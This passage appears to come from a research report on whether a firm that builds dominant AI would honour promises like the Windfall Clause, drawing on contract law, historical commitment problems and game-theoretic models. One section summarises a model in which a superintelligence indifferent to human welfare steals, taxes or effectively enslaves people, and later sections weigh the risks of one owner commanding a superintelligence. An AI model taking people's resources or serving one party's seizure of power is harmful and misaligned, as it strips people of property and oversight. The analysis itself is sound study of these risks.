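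The firm could also sell its AI to a company that had not signed. *The Windfall Clause* argues that this would make no financial sense. Suppose the AI is worth $9 trillion, of which $6 trillion would go to the distributor and $3 trillion to shareholders. The sale price would also count as profit, and the distributor would take its share, so shareholders would lose by accepting anything less than $9 trillion, even if the price were above $3 trillion. The argument assumes that the seller wants the highest price it can get, which isn't true if the same people own both companies.

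### Leike's ratio

Cullen O'Keefe, lead author on the Windfall Clause proposal, published Jan Leike's critique of it in *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022). O'Keefe is not fully convinced by the critique, but he says it helped inspire his later thinking about law-following AI.

Leike's imagined firm, with its $11 trillion a year, could spend up to $10 trillion on escaping the contract. The drafters have to work long before then, when nobody knows whether the windfall will happen, so they won't get a comparable budget. Leike supposes that they have $10 million, which he considers absurdly generous. The firm could then spend a million dollars on finding a loophole for every dollar the drafters had spent on preventing one. It might also have new managers by then, who felt no loyalty to the original promise.

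Leike looks at two famous cases to see whether courts have ever coped with such a mismatch. In the first, American tobacco companies settled with US states, agreeing to pay $206 billion over 25 years towards the cost of treating smokers. The states' legal fees came to more than $8 billion. If the states had outspent the companies by a million to one, the companies would have spent only about $8,000 defending themselves, and they surely spent far more.

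In the second case, known as McLibel, McDonald's sued two people in Britain in 1990 for distributing leaflets that accused it of destroying rainforests and mistreating animals. The defendants were a part-time bar worker who earned at most £65 a week and an unemployed postal worker. They could not get legal aid, so they represented themselves and spent about £30,000 over ten years, while McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars. The defendants lost and were ordered to pay £40,000, though the judge upheld some of their claims and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the trial had been unfair. Even in this case, McDonald's outspent its opponents by less than a thousand to one. Leike concludes that nobody knows whether the legal system would still work at a million to one.

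Leike's figure of $10 trillion is about five times what the firm would owe under the illustrative brackets. It fits a stricter version Bostrom had suggested earlier, in which a firm would share everything above perhaps $1 trillion a year. The difference hardly matters to Leike's argument, because even at the lower figure the firm could outspend the drafters by almost 200,000 to one.

A more serious problem is that the two precedents compare what each side spent on fighting the other, while Leike's ratio compares the cost of writing a contract with the cost of attacking it years later. The distributor could spend more on defending the contract than the drafters spent on writing it. Leike acknowledges this in a footnote, crediting Richard Ngo with the point that those who stood to receive the windfall would also have reason to spend trillions, if they could raise the money. The tobacco case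 suggests that they could raise at least some of it. The states' fees were so high because their lawyers were paid by results, and a lawyer promised 1% of $1.97 trillion could earn almost $20 billion.

### Would anybody be able to fight back?

Extra spending on lawyers probably also has diminishing returns. Brad West argued in a reply to O'Keefe's post that once a firm has examined all the evidence and hired excellent lawyers, the result depends more on the judge and the facts than on another trillion dollars. The McLibel case gives this some support, since two people without lawyers persuaded a judge on several points against one of the world's largest companies. But they could not call some of their witnesses because they could not afford the plane tickets, so litigants clearly need some money.

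West's argument is weaker if the firm spends its money outside the courtroom. It could renegotiate by lobbying for a law that cancelled the debt, or use its AI to look for loopholes that no human lawyer would find. *The Windfall Clause* suggests giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation. The distributor would need this access before the dispute began, because a firm trying to avoid payment would be unlikely to hand over its best legal tool.

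Paolo Bova, another participant in the discussion, expected that the firm would not be the only rich party. An AI capable of producing such profits would probably make the whole economy grow, and states, richer as a result, might pay for the distributor's case. Bova was very unsure about this, because some companies are already richer than some states, and a government doing well out of AI might not care about a charity's contract. The reply also assumes that the firm has not yet outgrown the rest of the economy. In Davidson's scenario, where it has, no comparably rich party would exist to pay for the lawsuit.

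O'Keefe thinks it matters a lot who receives the money. If the firm owed money separately to billions of people, few of them would find it worthwhile to sue, and they would struggle to organize. A single distributor would have a strong reason to enforce the contract, because it would receive the whole payment. He would also require the firm to pay the distributor's legal fees and accept standard conditions from loan agreements, such as rules about how it keeps its accounts and where it is based. He thinks the best option would be to turn the right to payment into a security that investors can trade, so that the firm would owe money to banks and pension funds with their own lawyers. Similarly, some states created financial derivatives to protect themselves against the risk of not receiving their tobacco money.

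A single recipient is easier to bargain with, though. A distributor facing ten years in court might accept a tenth of what it was owed, particularly if its managers wanted to start spending the money. Such a settlement would be lawful, but it could cost the public almost as much as if the firm had escaped its promise entirely. One partial remedy in *The Windfall Clause* is to give outsiders a contractual right to sue the distributor's managers if they fail to pursue its charitable purpose, which could include a right to challenge a low settlement.

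### What the distributor would win

A court usually orders someone who breaks a contract to pay damages, a sum meant to put the other party in the position it would have been in if the promise had been kept. Less often, it orders specific performance, which means doing what was promised. If a firm had earned its windfall and did not pay the promised share, the remedy would be straightforward, because the court could calculate the amount owed from the firm's accounts.

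Breaking the contract earlier could be much cheaper. Suppose a firm's managers privately believe that one of its divisions has an 80% chance of building AGI, and that success would mean owing the distributor payments worth $1 trillion. The managers sell the division to a company that never signed the contract. The buyer pays in its own shares, which the firm passes on to its shareholders. The shareholders still own the future AGI business, but the contract no longer applies to it. They don't mind if the price was low, because they own shares in both the seller and the buyer.

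The distributor sues and proves that the sale was a breach. To calculate damages, the judge has to estimate what the distributor lost, and sceptical experts persuade her that the division had only a 1% chance of success. She awards $10 billion. By its managers' own estimate, keeping the promise would have cost the firm $800 billion, so it has saved $790 billion by breaking the contract and losing in court. Economists call this an efficient breach. The contract cost the firm little to sign because its chance of success was low, and the damages were small for the same reason.

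The award could be even smaller in an English court. Since *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), English judges have limited damages to losses that both sides could have foreseen, when they made the contract, as a likely result of a breach. They estimate the value of a lost chance, but award nothing for one they consider merely speculative. A claim that one division of a company would soon earn more than 1% of world output might sound speculative until it happened. The distributor would also have to show what the managers had believed. Most of the evidence would have to come from the company's own records, and the managers could have held the important conversations in private.

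If a court ordered specific performance, it would not have to value the firm's future profits. But English judges choose whether to grant it, and they normally refuse if damages would be an adequate remedy, which is a problem for a contract whose whole purpose is to pay money. They also usually refuse if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would make the firm break its contract with an innocent buyer. So in the example, a buyer who knew nothing of the plan could keep the division.

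These rules matter because Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, is based in London. Delaware law looks more favourable to enforcement. American courts generally read a duty of good faith into every contract, which would help against a firm that followed the letter of its promise while defeating its purpose. English courts have traditionally resisted this and tend to interpret even an explicit good faith clause narrowly. American courts are also readier to enforce a promise to a charity even if the charity gave nothing in return.

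However, Delaware law does not remove the difficulty with damages. *The Windfall Clause* examines that law mainly to show that shareholders could not stop a payment. One of its arguments is that their loss would be purely financial and easy to calculate, so a judge would not need to forbid the payment. A firm could likewise oppose specific performance by arguing that the distributor's loss was purely financial. No court has ruled on a contract like this, and judges in either place might be more willing to intervene than past cases suggest.

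Better drafting could help somewhat. The firm and the distributor could agree in advance that a windfall is a realistic possibility, so that the firm could not later call it speculation. But an English judge might strike out that term as a penalty if it led to damages out of all proportion to the distributor's interest. The parties could instead leave the estimate to a panel of AI experts, though the firm would probably insist on appointing some sceptics. A duty to notify the distributor before selling any AI business might be more useful, because the distributor could then ask a court to block the sale, which is much easier than undoing it.

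### Promising shares instead of money

The contract could require the firm to issue shares to the distributor once the firm's profits passed the threshold. The distributor would then receive part of all future profits as an owner. A promise of shares could make specific performance more likely, because English courts often accept that money cannot replace shares in a private company, which nobody can buy on the open market. A listed company would have to promise a special class of shares for the same argument to work.

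Directors would also owe the distributor the duties they owe to other shareholders, so it could object as one of the owners if they sold the AI division cheaply to friends. The arrangement would be more secure if the firm issued the shares when it signed, while they were worth very little, and placed them in a trust. The distributor would then not have to rely on the firm to hand anything over once the firm was powerful. But *The Windfall Clause* recommends shares without votes, to avoid legal complications, so the distributor would have no say in who ran the company or what it did with its AI.

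Shares also create a problem, which comes from trying to be fair to new investors. If a firm has promised to give away up to half of its future profits, investors may prefer a rival that has promised nothing, and the more public-spirited firm could lose the race to AGI for lack of money. *The Windfall Clause* suggests letting the firm sell new shares whose claim on the windfall comes before the distributor's.

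One way to do this is to apply the contract only to profits belonging to the shares that existed when the firm signed. Suppose there were 80, and the firm then sold 10 more. The top rate would fall from 50% of profits to 50% × 80/90, or about 44%. A start-up that raised money many times and paid its staff in new shares might eventually have 8,000. The original 80 would then be 1% of the total, and the top rate would be 0.5%. The firm could then buy back the original shares with money raised from new ones, leaving the distributor with nothing.

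Each step in this process is normal for a growing company, so a court might find it hard to say when fundraising had become evasion. The distributor could preserve its percentage by asking for extra shares whenever the firm issued new ones, but new investors would then be giving up part of their profits again, which was the problem the exemption was supposed to solve. Calculating the payment from the firm's total profits, as the original brackets do, prevents dilution but leaves the firm at a disadvantage when it raises money.

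### A judgment that nobody can enforce

These protections help the distributor win its case or get a larger award. They are useful against evasion, because a firm that looks for loopholes still intends to obey the court if it loses. They do not help against a firm that loses and refuses to pay. *The Windfall Clause* acknowledges that the contract alone probably could not deal with deliberate defiance.

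The full-length version of *The Windfall Clause* also points out that any firm owing large sums under the contract would by definition be one of the most powerful actors in the world. It could bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and police. The paper's proposed precautions include choosing a country with reliable courts and wide legal reach, which is sensible while that country's police can still seize the firm's assets. Whether they could seize a dominant firm's assets depends on the balance of force between the firm and the state, which the contract's wording cannot change.

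The small early payments might give some warning if the firm were going to break its promise. With world output at $120 trillion, the firm would start paying when its profits passed $120 billion and would reach the 20% bracket at $1.2 trillion. If its profits tripled every year, they would take about two years to grow from the first threshold to the second. If they doubled every month, as the company's capital does in Davidson's fastest example, they would take less than four months, and the firm might not owe any small annual payment before the first enormous one. In the slower case, a refusal to pay would alert the state while it could still act. Payment would be much less informative, because the firm would be giving up less than 1% of its profits while a court could still take the money anyway.

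## Game theory: when does a stronger party keep its word?

### The commitment problem

A firm might sign a contract intending to pay, then find years later that it would be better off refusing. If the other parties can foresee this, they have little reason to believe the promise even when it is signed. This is a commitment problem, in which a party can't make a promise believable now because it will later be able to break it without penalty. Much of the research on commitment problems concerns states and kings, which are useful comparisons because they often had no higher court that could force them to pay.

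In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. One reason is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. He compares them to two gunslingers in a place without an effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Neither can rely on the other to keep a truce, though both would gain from one. People who expect to meet again usually have a reason to behave well, but that doesn't help here, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

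Fearon's account of rising powers better fits a firm on its way to dominance. In it, one state is growing stronger and its neighbour knows it. The rising state wants to avoid a war, so it promises to keep its future demands modest. Once it is stronger, though, it can demand more, and the neighbour will have to agree.

Suppose a rising state and its neighbour divide something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's share at 90% of this year's. Everything they will ever divide is then worth 10 today, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The neighbour has a 50% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance from next year on, and it would lose 0.5 by fighting, whatever the outcome. Fighting now therefore gives it an expected 4.5. If the neighbour keeps the peace, the most the rising state can offer it this year is everything, which is worth 1. From next year, the rising state will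 leave it just enough to make war not worthwhile, which is 0.05 a year, or 0.45 in today's terms. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.45 to the neighbour, so it attacks.

The neighbour in this example fears having to accept a worse peace later, even though it doesn't expect an invasion. Neither side has misjudged the other's intentions, so a sincere assurance of goodwill would change nothing. Fearon thinks a similar problem may have contributed to the 1939 war between Finland and the Soviet Union. The Finns refused to give up some tiny islands partly because they couldn't trust Stalin not to use them to press for more.

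*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states racing towards superintelligence and argues that the risk of a pre-emptive war is significant. The theory may also apply to a government and an AI company in its territory, though Fearon did not write about companies. A chief executive might sincerely promise that the company will obey the law after it builds AGI. An official who believed the promise was sincere could still worry about what the company would demand once nobody could refuse, and might want to take control of the company while that was still possible. Forethought expects governments to intervene in this way.

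The rising party can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. Before it became dominant, a company could similarly give the state some control over its data centres. But it would have to give up enough control to make itself weaker.

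### Why the rich gave the poor the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) uses the commitment problem to explain why rich elites in the nineteenth century gave the vote to poor people, who could then use it to tax the elites.

In their model, a rich elite runs the government and a poor majority can overthrow it, but only in years when conditions favour a revolt. In such a year the elite can offer the poor money or the vote. The poor know that the money will stop when the danger passes. If dangerous years are rare, a promise of further payments is worth little to them, and they will revolt unless they get the vote. Once they have it, they set the taxes themselves and no longer need the elite's promise.

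In the model, the elite is less likely to give the poor the vote if they are well organized and can threaten revolt often, because the threat returns often enough to make the elite keep paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, set up a welfare state. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they have since corrected the formal proposition behind this result, so the reasoning matters more here than the proposition's exact terms.

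The history fits the theory fairly well. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, though Britain had also fought a world war by then. The reforms may also have come from changes in elites' values, rival factions seeking new supporters, or pressure from the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably contributed, but think the threat of revolution mattered most in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

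In years when revolt is impossible, the elite in the model pays nothing and gives nobody the vote. A dominant firm whose machines could put down any uprising would be in that position every year. The vote also works as a commitment only because the model assumes that nobody can take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by arguing that people are hard to exclude once they can vote and have formed parties. An elite with automated police might find excluding them much easier.

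### The king who could not borrow

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe two ways for a ruler to become trustworthy. He can build a record of keeping his promises, or he can accept rules he cannot change alone. They find that rulers very seldom managed the first, because they eventually broke their agreements under the pressure of war and debt.

The Stuart kings of seventeenth-century England had a particularly bad record of repaying loans. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. When the year ended, he paid the interest but demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years, and the lenders did not get their principal back until 1628. The lenders couldn't expect much help from the courts, because the kings dismissed judges who ruled against the Crown.

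After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament represented people with money to lend, and it had helped remove two kings within living memory. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the 1730s. North and Weingast conclude that people lent the king more because he had less power to cheat them.

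The interest rates are weaker evidence than they look. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, a later paper that borrows the title, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high for decades after the revolution and even rose, and that rates moved with wars and political unrest. Lenders may have wanted to see the new rules survive a few crises before trusting them.

The king accepted limits on his power in exchange for enough tax revenue from Parliament to fight a major war against France. A firm that can pay for everything itself has no such reason to accept limits, so anyone who wants to bind it should probably do so while it is still raising money. North and Weingast add that the earlier rebellion against the crown would probably have failed if England's kings had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did.

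Research on medieval kings found that they generally repaid their debts. The exceptions tended to come when a king found a second, more plentiful source of money. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the country's Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France seized the wealth of the Templars in similar circumstances. Both kings still needed money but could now get it from others. AGI could similarly give a firm a second source of almost everything it now gets from its workers and suppliers.

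### Promises that enforce themselves

A promise can hold without a court if breaking it would cost more in future business than it would gain today. Game theorists call such an agreement self-enforcing.

Suppose a firm earns 30 a year by keeping its agreements with a partner, which could be a supplier, a workforce or a whole country. If it cheats, it earns 100 in the first year but only 10 in each later year, because the partner stops cooperating. If it keeps its word, it earns 70 less in the first year than it would by cheating, and 20 more in each later year.

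Whether that is a good deal depends on the firm's patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of receiving 1 next year. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 values next year's 100 as much as 90 today. Keeping faith pays if

30 / (1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 10δ / (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of earning 30 every year forever, and the right side is the value of taking 100 now and 10 in every later year. The inequality holds if δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Only a firm that discounted the future by more than about 29% a year would cheat, and few companies use a rate that high.

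Now suppose automation makes the partner less useful while everything else stays the same. The last two columns of the table show the values for a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year (a discount factor of about 0.91).

| Yearly earnings from keeping faith | Lowest discount factor at which it pays | Value of keeping faith at 10% | Value of cheating at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.78 | 330 | 200 |
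| 12 | 0.98 | 132 | 200 |
| 10 | None below 1 | 110 | 200 |

The firm now has a reason to cheat, even though it is no greedier or less patient than before. When the partner's cooperation adds only 2 a year, the firm keeps its word only if it discounts the future by less than about 2.3% a year. When cooperation adds nothing, the partner has nothing to withdraw, so even an extremely patient firm does better by cheating.

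Satiation would reduce the immediate gain from cheating. If the owner were so rich that the 100 felt like only 15, a firm earning 12 a year from the relationship would need a discount factor of only 0.6 to keep its word. But if the firm earned 10 a year with or without the relationship, it would still cheat to get the 15, so an owner with no scruples and no use for the partner will break a promise for a very small gain.

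Patience also depends on how safe the firm feels. North and Weingast point out that kings whose survival was at stake discounted the future heavily, and often broke their agreements under the strain of a major war. Suppose the firm in the first row thinks there is a 20% chance each year that the state will take it over and end its profits. That reduces its effective discount factor from 0.91 to about 0.73, which is below the threshold of 0.78, so it cheats. Threatening a takeover to discipline a powerful firm could therefore encourage it to cheat while it still can. A threat that depended on the firm's behaviour would work better, because the firm could avoid the takeover by keeping its word.

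### Four limits on a stronger party

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what would stop a superintelligence from taking everything people own. He models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To make them it needs zinc, which it can buy from people or steal. He weakens people's position step by step to see how much protection they have left.

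Thompson doesn't discuss dominant firms, so applying his results to one is an inference. The mathematics depends only on what each side gains and loses, so it could describe any strong party that cares only about its own gains and losses. But a firm's owners are people, who can disagree with one another and may care about those they deal with.

| Model | The AI's outcomes, from best to worst | When it holds back | What people get |
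|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Unpunished theft, trade, punished theft | Punishing it costs people less than the theft | Honest trade |
| Flight to rivals | Theft, skimming, what it can take after people leave, trade | It is patient enough | Limited theft |
| Encompassing interest | Theft, taxation, what it can take from a ruined population, trade | It is patient enough | Limited theft |
| Trading on credit | Stealing a large output, trade, ignoring people, stealing what they need to subsist | It is patient enough | Payment in advance |

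In the **sanctions** model, the AI first chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. They punish it only if doing so costs them less than letting it go. Suppose a theft does $50 billion of harm. If punishing it would cost $20 billion, the AI expects to be punished and buys the zinc. If the AI also runs the power grid and punishing it would cost $200 billion, the AI expects people to put up with the theft.

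A state can therefore have the power to punish a firm and still be unable to make a believable threat. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic was believable because the department could manage without Claude. Thompson adds that people might sensibly tolerate small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. A firm could exploit this by committing many breaches, each too small to justify a lawsuit. But his model has only one round. A state that expected many more disputes might accept a loss on the first to show that it would carry out its threats.

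Next, Thompson assumes that sanctions no longer work but that there are several equally strong AIs, each controlling its own area. People can now respond to theft by **fleeing to a rival** with part of their ability to produce zinc. If the local AI takes everything, they leave for good. It can avoid this by skimming, which means taking little enough that they stay. Let S be what it gets from taking everything once, T what it gets each year from skimming, and s what it gets each year after people have left. It skims if

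δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

This is the condition from the example of the firm and its partner, where S was 100, T was 30 and s was 10. The nearest equivalent for a firm is customers or suppliers who can move to another AI company. They lose this protection if the companies collude or one becomes dominant.

In the third model people cannot leave. The AI may still show some restraint, because it now has what the economist Mancur Olson called an **encompassing interest**, a stake in its subjects' output that gives a ruler reason not to ruin them. Thompson draws on Olson's work, some of it with Martin McGuire, on why a secure autocrat taxes his subjects instead of robbing them. If the AI takes all the zinc, people have less reason to mine more, so a patient AI takes a moderate share every year. The same inequality determines when it does so. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because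 it has no natural lifespan. That reason doesn't apply to a firm's human owner, though the firm could outlive him.

The AI might even limit its own power, for example by fixing the tax rate or promising a fair hearing before it takes anything, if that encouraged people to produce more. Rulers have sometimes done the same. A company could be in a similar position, as the East India Company was when it taxed the people of Bengal.

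Even with flight or an encompassing interest, the AI in Thompson's model never trades honestly, because Thompson assumes that robbing even a depleted population is more profitable than buying at the market price. People keep part of what they produce, but only because the AI wants more of it later. Thompson accepts that the same logic covers slavery, where a patient owner would feed and educate people if that made them more productive. A firm that behaved this way might keep the public alive and fairly comfortable while breaking every contract it had signed.

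In the last model, **trading on credit**, the AI has only one chance to take anything. It has no future income to protect, so it would steal whatever it found. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves hardly anything to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it then has to pay before they mine it. Thompson takes the idea from Peter Leeson's study of bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. If ignoring people is worth 6 to the AI and trading with them is worth 10, it will pay in advance as long as zinc delivered later is worth at least 60% as much to it as zinc now.

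Thompson presents this as the bleakest case, but by his own payoffs people do better here than when the AI taxes them, provided the AI is patient enough to pay. The result depends on some generous assumptions. The AI can seize what little people have if they take the payment and mine nothing, but the game ends once they deliver the zinc, so the AI can't take the payment back. It also can't force people to work. Finally, millions of people would have to hold back their output together, even though each might be tempted to produce a little extra.

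Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, happens only if people can't impose believable sanctions, they have no way to leave, and the AI is short-sighted. That makes catastrophe less likely than a simple comparison of strength would suggest. But for the AI to hold back, people must also have something it wants, a condition Thompson treats mainly as a special case.

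### If the firm needs nobody

Thompson ends his paper with Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. An online essay from 2023, *The benevolence of the butcher*, uses the same remark to argue the opposite. Machines have so far multiplied what workers can do, so owners have needed workers, and both sides have had to bargain. AGI combined with good robots would replace the workers. In the essay's example, 10,000 people own all the automated production. They could trade with one another and leave everybody else to fend for themselves. Striking would be useless because the owners would not need anyone else's labour.

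The worry extends to taxpayers and customers. *The Intelligence Curse* extends the comparison with oil states to companies, arguing that they, like governments, would lose their reason to invest in people if their income came from AI. A dominant firm would not even need customers if its owners could have the machines make whatever they wanted.

In Thompson's inequality, automation lowers T towards s. The threat of flight and the firm's encompassing interest then no longer restrain it, however patient it is. Trading on credit also fails, because a firm that doesn't want people's output won't pay for it in advance. Only sanctions can work against a firm that wants nothing from people, because sanctions depend on people's ability to harm the firm.

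Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. He argues that it would have little reason to steal, though it might still do great damage by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they would pay with if they had nothing it wanted.

His point about theft is also less reassuring for anyone the firm owes money to. In his models, people own the zinc and the AI has to act to get it, whereas under a Windfall Clause the firm holds the money and can break its promise by doing nothing. A self-sufficient firm might have no use for a farmer's field and leave it alone, but still refuse to pay the farmer the share of profits it had promised.

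### What people might still have to offer

The most likely answer to this worry is that the firm would never be completely self-sufficient, because people and states would still own land, minerals and places to build power stations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that if wages shrank as a share of the economy, most income would come from capital and land, so landowners might do very well. But land gives people less protection than work does, because a worker who has been robbed may stop working, whereas the firm could drive away the owner of a copper deposit and still mine just as much copper. Natural resources therefore increase the gain from stealing without giving the firm much reason to keep the owners happy. They protect their owners mainly if someone still defends the owners' rights, or if the owners can make the resources useless to a thief.

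Human work may remain valuable for some time. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that physical work could take longer to automate than mental work. Thompson makes a more general argument from comparative advantage. Suppose an AI's time is worth $1,000 an hour when it designs new materials. It would gain by paying a person $50 an hour to run a zinc mine, even if it could run the mine better itself. This assumes the AI's time stays scarce. If the firm could add another hour of computing for $2, it would have no reason to pay a person more than about $2 for the same work, and that might not buy enough food.

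Even a modest need for people would make a real difference, though. In the example of the firm and its partner, if cooperation added 5 a year, the firm would keep its word as long as it discounted the future by less than about 6% a year. If cooperation added only 2 a year, the limit would be 2.3%. The protection would weaken gradually as robots improved, which might give people time to secure more lasting protection.

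A third source of leverage is legitimacy. One reply to *The benevolence of the butcher* pointed out that owners also depend on others, since almost everything a capitalist has is a legal title and the expectation that the police and courts will uphold it. A firm that openly defied the courts might weaken the law that protects its shareholders from one another and from its chief executive. The reply added that states collect taxes by threatening force, not by relying on companies' generosity. Reliable AI might even strengthen formal authority, because machines could be built to obey the officials who legally command them.

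According to the essay, institutions would probably survive for a while out of habit, until powerful people gradually discovered what they could get away with. Much depends on whom the machines obey. Owners need the law if the machines obey whoever holds the legal title, but a person whom the machines obey regardless of the law doesn't need it.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) think it may be too fatalistic to worry that people will lose support once their labour has no value. Almost every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour the market doesn't value much, including the elderly and the disabled. This is good evidence that people don't need to be productive to receive support, but weaker evidence about a world in which nobody's labour matters. Today's taxpayers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and the recipients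 can vote in a state that depends on a working population.

Rival firms could help by giving people somewhere else to go, as in Thompson's second model, and they might also discipline one another. Trammell and Ho observe that if one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others' taxes pay for the legal system that makes him pay. They imagine a similar arrangement among the owners of robots, in which each cooperates with the others only if they all make an annual payment to the rest of the population. But a shock could upset it, or the owners could agree to stop paying, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. Other companies might also go on trading with a firm that had cheated only the public, just as Italian merchants who watched Edward I rob the Jews did not necessarily conclude that he would rob them too.

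Rivals would compete for people's business only if people still had something to offer. Some writers therefore look for a substitute for the strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving people leverage like that of workers who can withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho describe an extreme version, in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment and a switch that can shut it down. This would let people threaten to withdraw cooperation again, but it might also let them damage machines that everyone relied on.

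### Owners with a conscience

In all these models, the strong party cares only about material gain. People often care about other things too, and economists can represent this by changing the payoffs. Suppose the owner in the numerical example would give up 90 to avoid the shame of cheating. Cheating would then be worth only 10 to her in the first year, no more than she would earn by keeping her word to a partner who had nothing to offer, so she would have no reason to cheat, whatever her discount factor.

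An owner might also pay because she cared about other people's welfare, particularly if a tiny part of her fortune would make them comfortable. Changes of heart among the powerful may have helped extend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think changes in values probably contributed, especially in the case of women.

Such motives would matter most at a dominant firm. While a firm needs its partners, even a selfish owner would keep its promises, so the owner's conscience makes little difference. Once the firm needs nobody, the owner's character could decide whether it pays. Game theory can't show how many owners would feel ashamed, or how much they would give up to avoid the shame. It also can't rule out an owner who enjoys having power over others and would refuse to pay them even a trivial sum, because the money would make them less dependent on him.

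## Philosophical argument: would an owner with everything have reason to hoard?

### Greed, fear and ignorance

An owner who needs nobody might still treat people well, and the argument from satiation gives reasons to expect this. Its fullest defence is Seth Herd's LessWrong essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). Herd imagines one person in secure command of an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that follows instructions, with no rival. The essay isn't about companies, but the controlling owner of a dominant firm might end up in that position.

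In this account, past rulers did most of their harm out of greed, fear or ignorance, and seldom because they enjoyed it. Leopold II of Belgium brutalized the Congolese for the rubber trade. Most monarchs risked torture and death for themselves and their families if they lost power. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd thinks that under dictatorships, famines from bad management have killed perhaps ten times as many people as malice has.

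An owner with a loyal superintelligence would have no use for other people's labour or land, nobody to fear, and an adviser that knew the truth. Making everyone else richer than a king would take one instruction and almost no sacrifice. Herd believes the vast majority of people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, so most owners would give the instruction.

Some of the history is thinly sourced. In a long passage on Russian serfdom, Herd argues that nobles exploited their serfs for money and were rarely sadistic, but admits to knowing about the period only from asking AI models.

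Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance that the person in control would be cruel enough to make the future horrible at 1–10%. He calls these guesses unreliable because he found almost no other close analysis of the question. He would prefer to slow AI development down, but he claims that a single owner would be less dangerous than millions of people with AI that could design new weapons.

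The guesses also don't measure whether the owner would keep agreements. Herd defines a good outcome roughly as one that the people living in it, and thoughtful people today, would approve of. An owner could break every contract he had signed and still produce such an outcome.

### The same history, read the other way

Herd's essay grew out of a debate with another LessWrong user, cousin_it, who draws the opposite lesson from some of the same cases. Leopold was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. Since he was the same man in both countries, cousin_it concludes that the difference in power mattered most. But Leopold also wanted rubber from the Congo and not from Belgium, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of power.

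cousin_it isn't reassured that an owner with AI wouldn't need anyone's labour, because the early United States had little need of Native Americans' labour and still drove them off their land. An owner with land to spare might be kinder, but he could give the surplus to creatures he had designed and liked better than the existing population. Even a well-meaning owner could impose his religion or ideology on everyone.

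Much of the disagreement was about competition. Herd expects it to end fairly soon, after which even 1% of the owner's resources would be enough to make everyone rich. In cousin_it's view, competition can consume any amount of resources, and an owner who spends on the public will lose to one who doesn't.

A dominant firm would probably start out in the situation cousin_it describes. It might be strong enough to ignore a court years before it was safe from its own government, foreign states and other AI developers. Herd thinks that competing for power makes people behave worse, so his theory gives little comfort about those years, when the firm's owner would not yet feel secure.

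### What a gift costs a rich owner

Economists often represent satiation with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. If an owner with wealth W gives away G, the loss of satisfaction is

ln W − ln(W − G)

An owner with wealth of 100 who gives away 10 loses about 0.105 units of utility. An owner with 10,000 who gives away the same amount loses about 0.001 units, roughly a hundredth as much. But if each gives away 10% of their wealth, both lose about 0.105 units, because the formula reduces to ln(1/0.9) for any wealth W.

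Utility need not be logarithmic, so the table compares an owner with logarithmic utility to one whose wants are satisfied faster and one whose wants are never satisfied. The units are set so that an extra dollar is worth the same to all three owners when their wealth is 100.

| The owner's wants | Gift of 10 from 100 | Gift of 10 from 10,000 | Gift of 10% from 100 | Gift of 10% from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
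| Fill up fast (utility −100/W) | 0.111 | 0.00001 | 0.111 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic (ln W) | 0.105 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Never fill up (W/100) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Because their wants fill up, the first two owners find it easy to give up a fixed amount they have promised. Giving up a promised share of the fortune is easy only for the first, whose wants fill up faster than logarithmic utility implies. For the owner whose wants never fill up, giving up that share becomes a hundred times more painful as the fortune grows.

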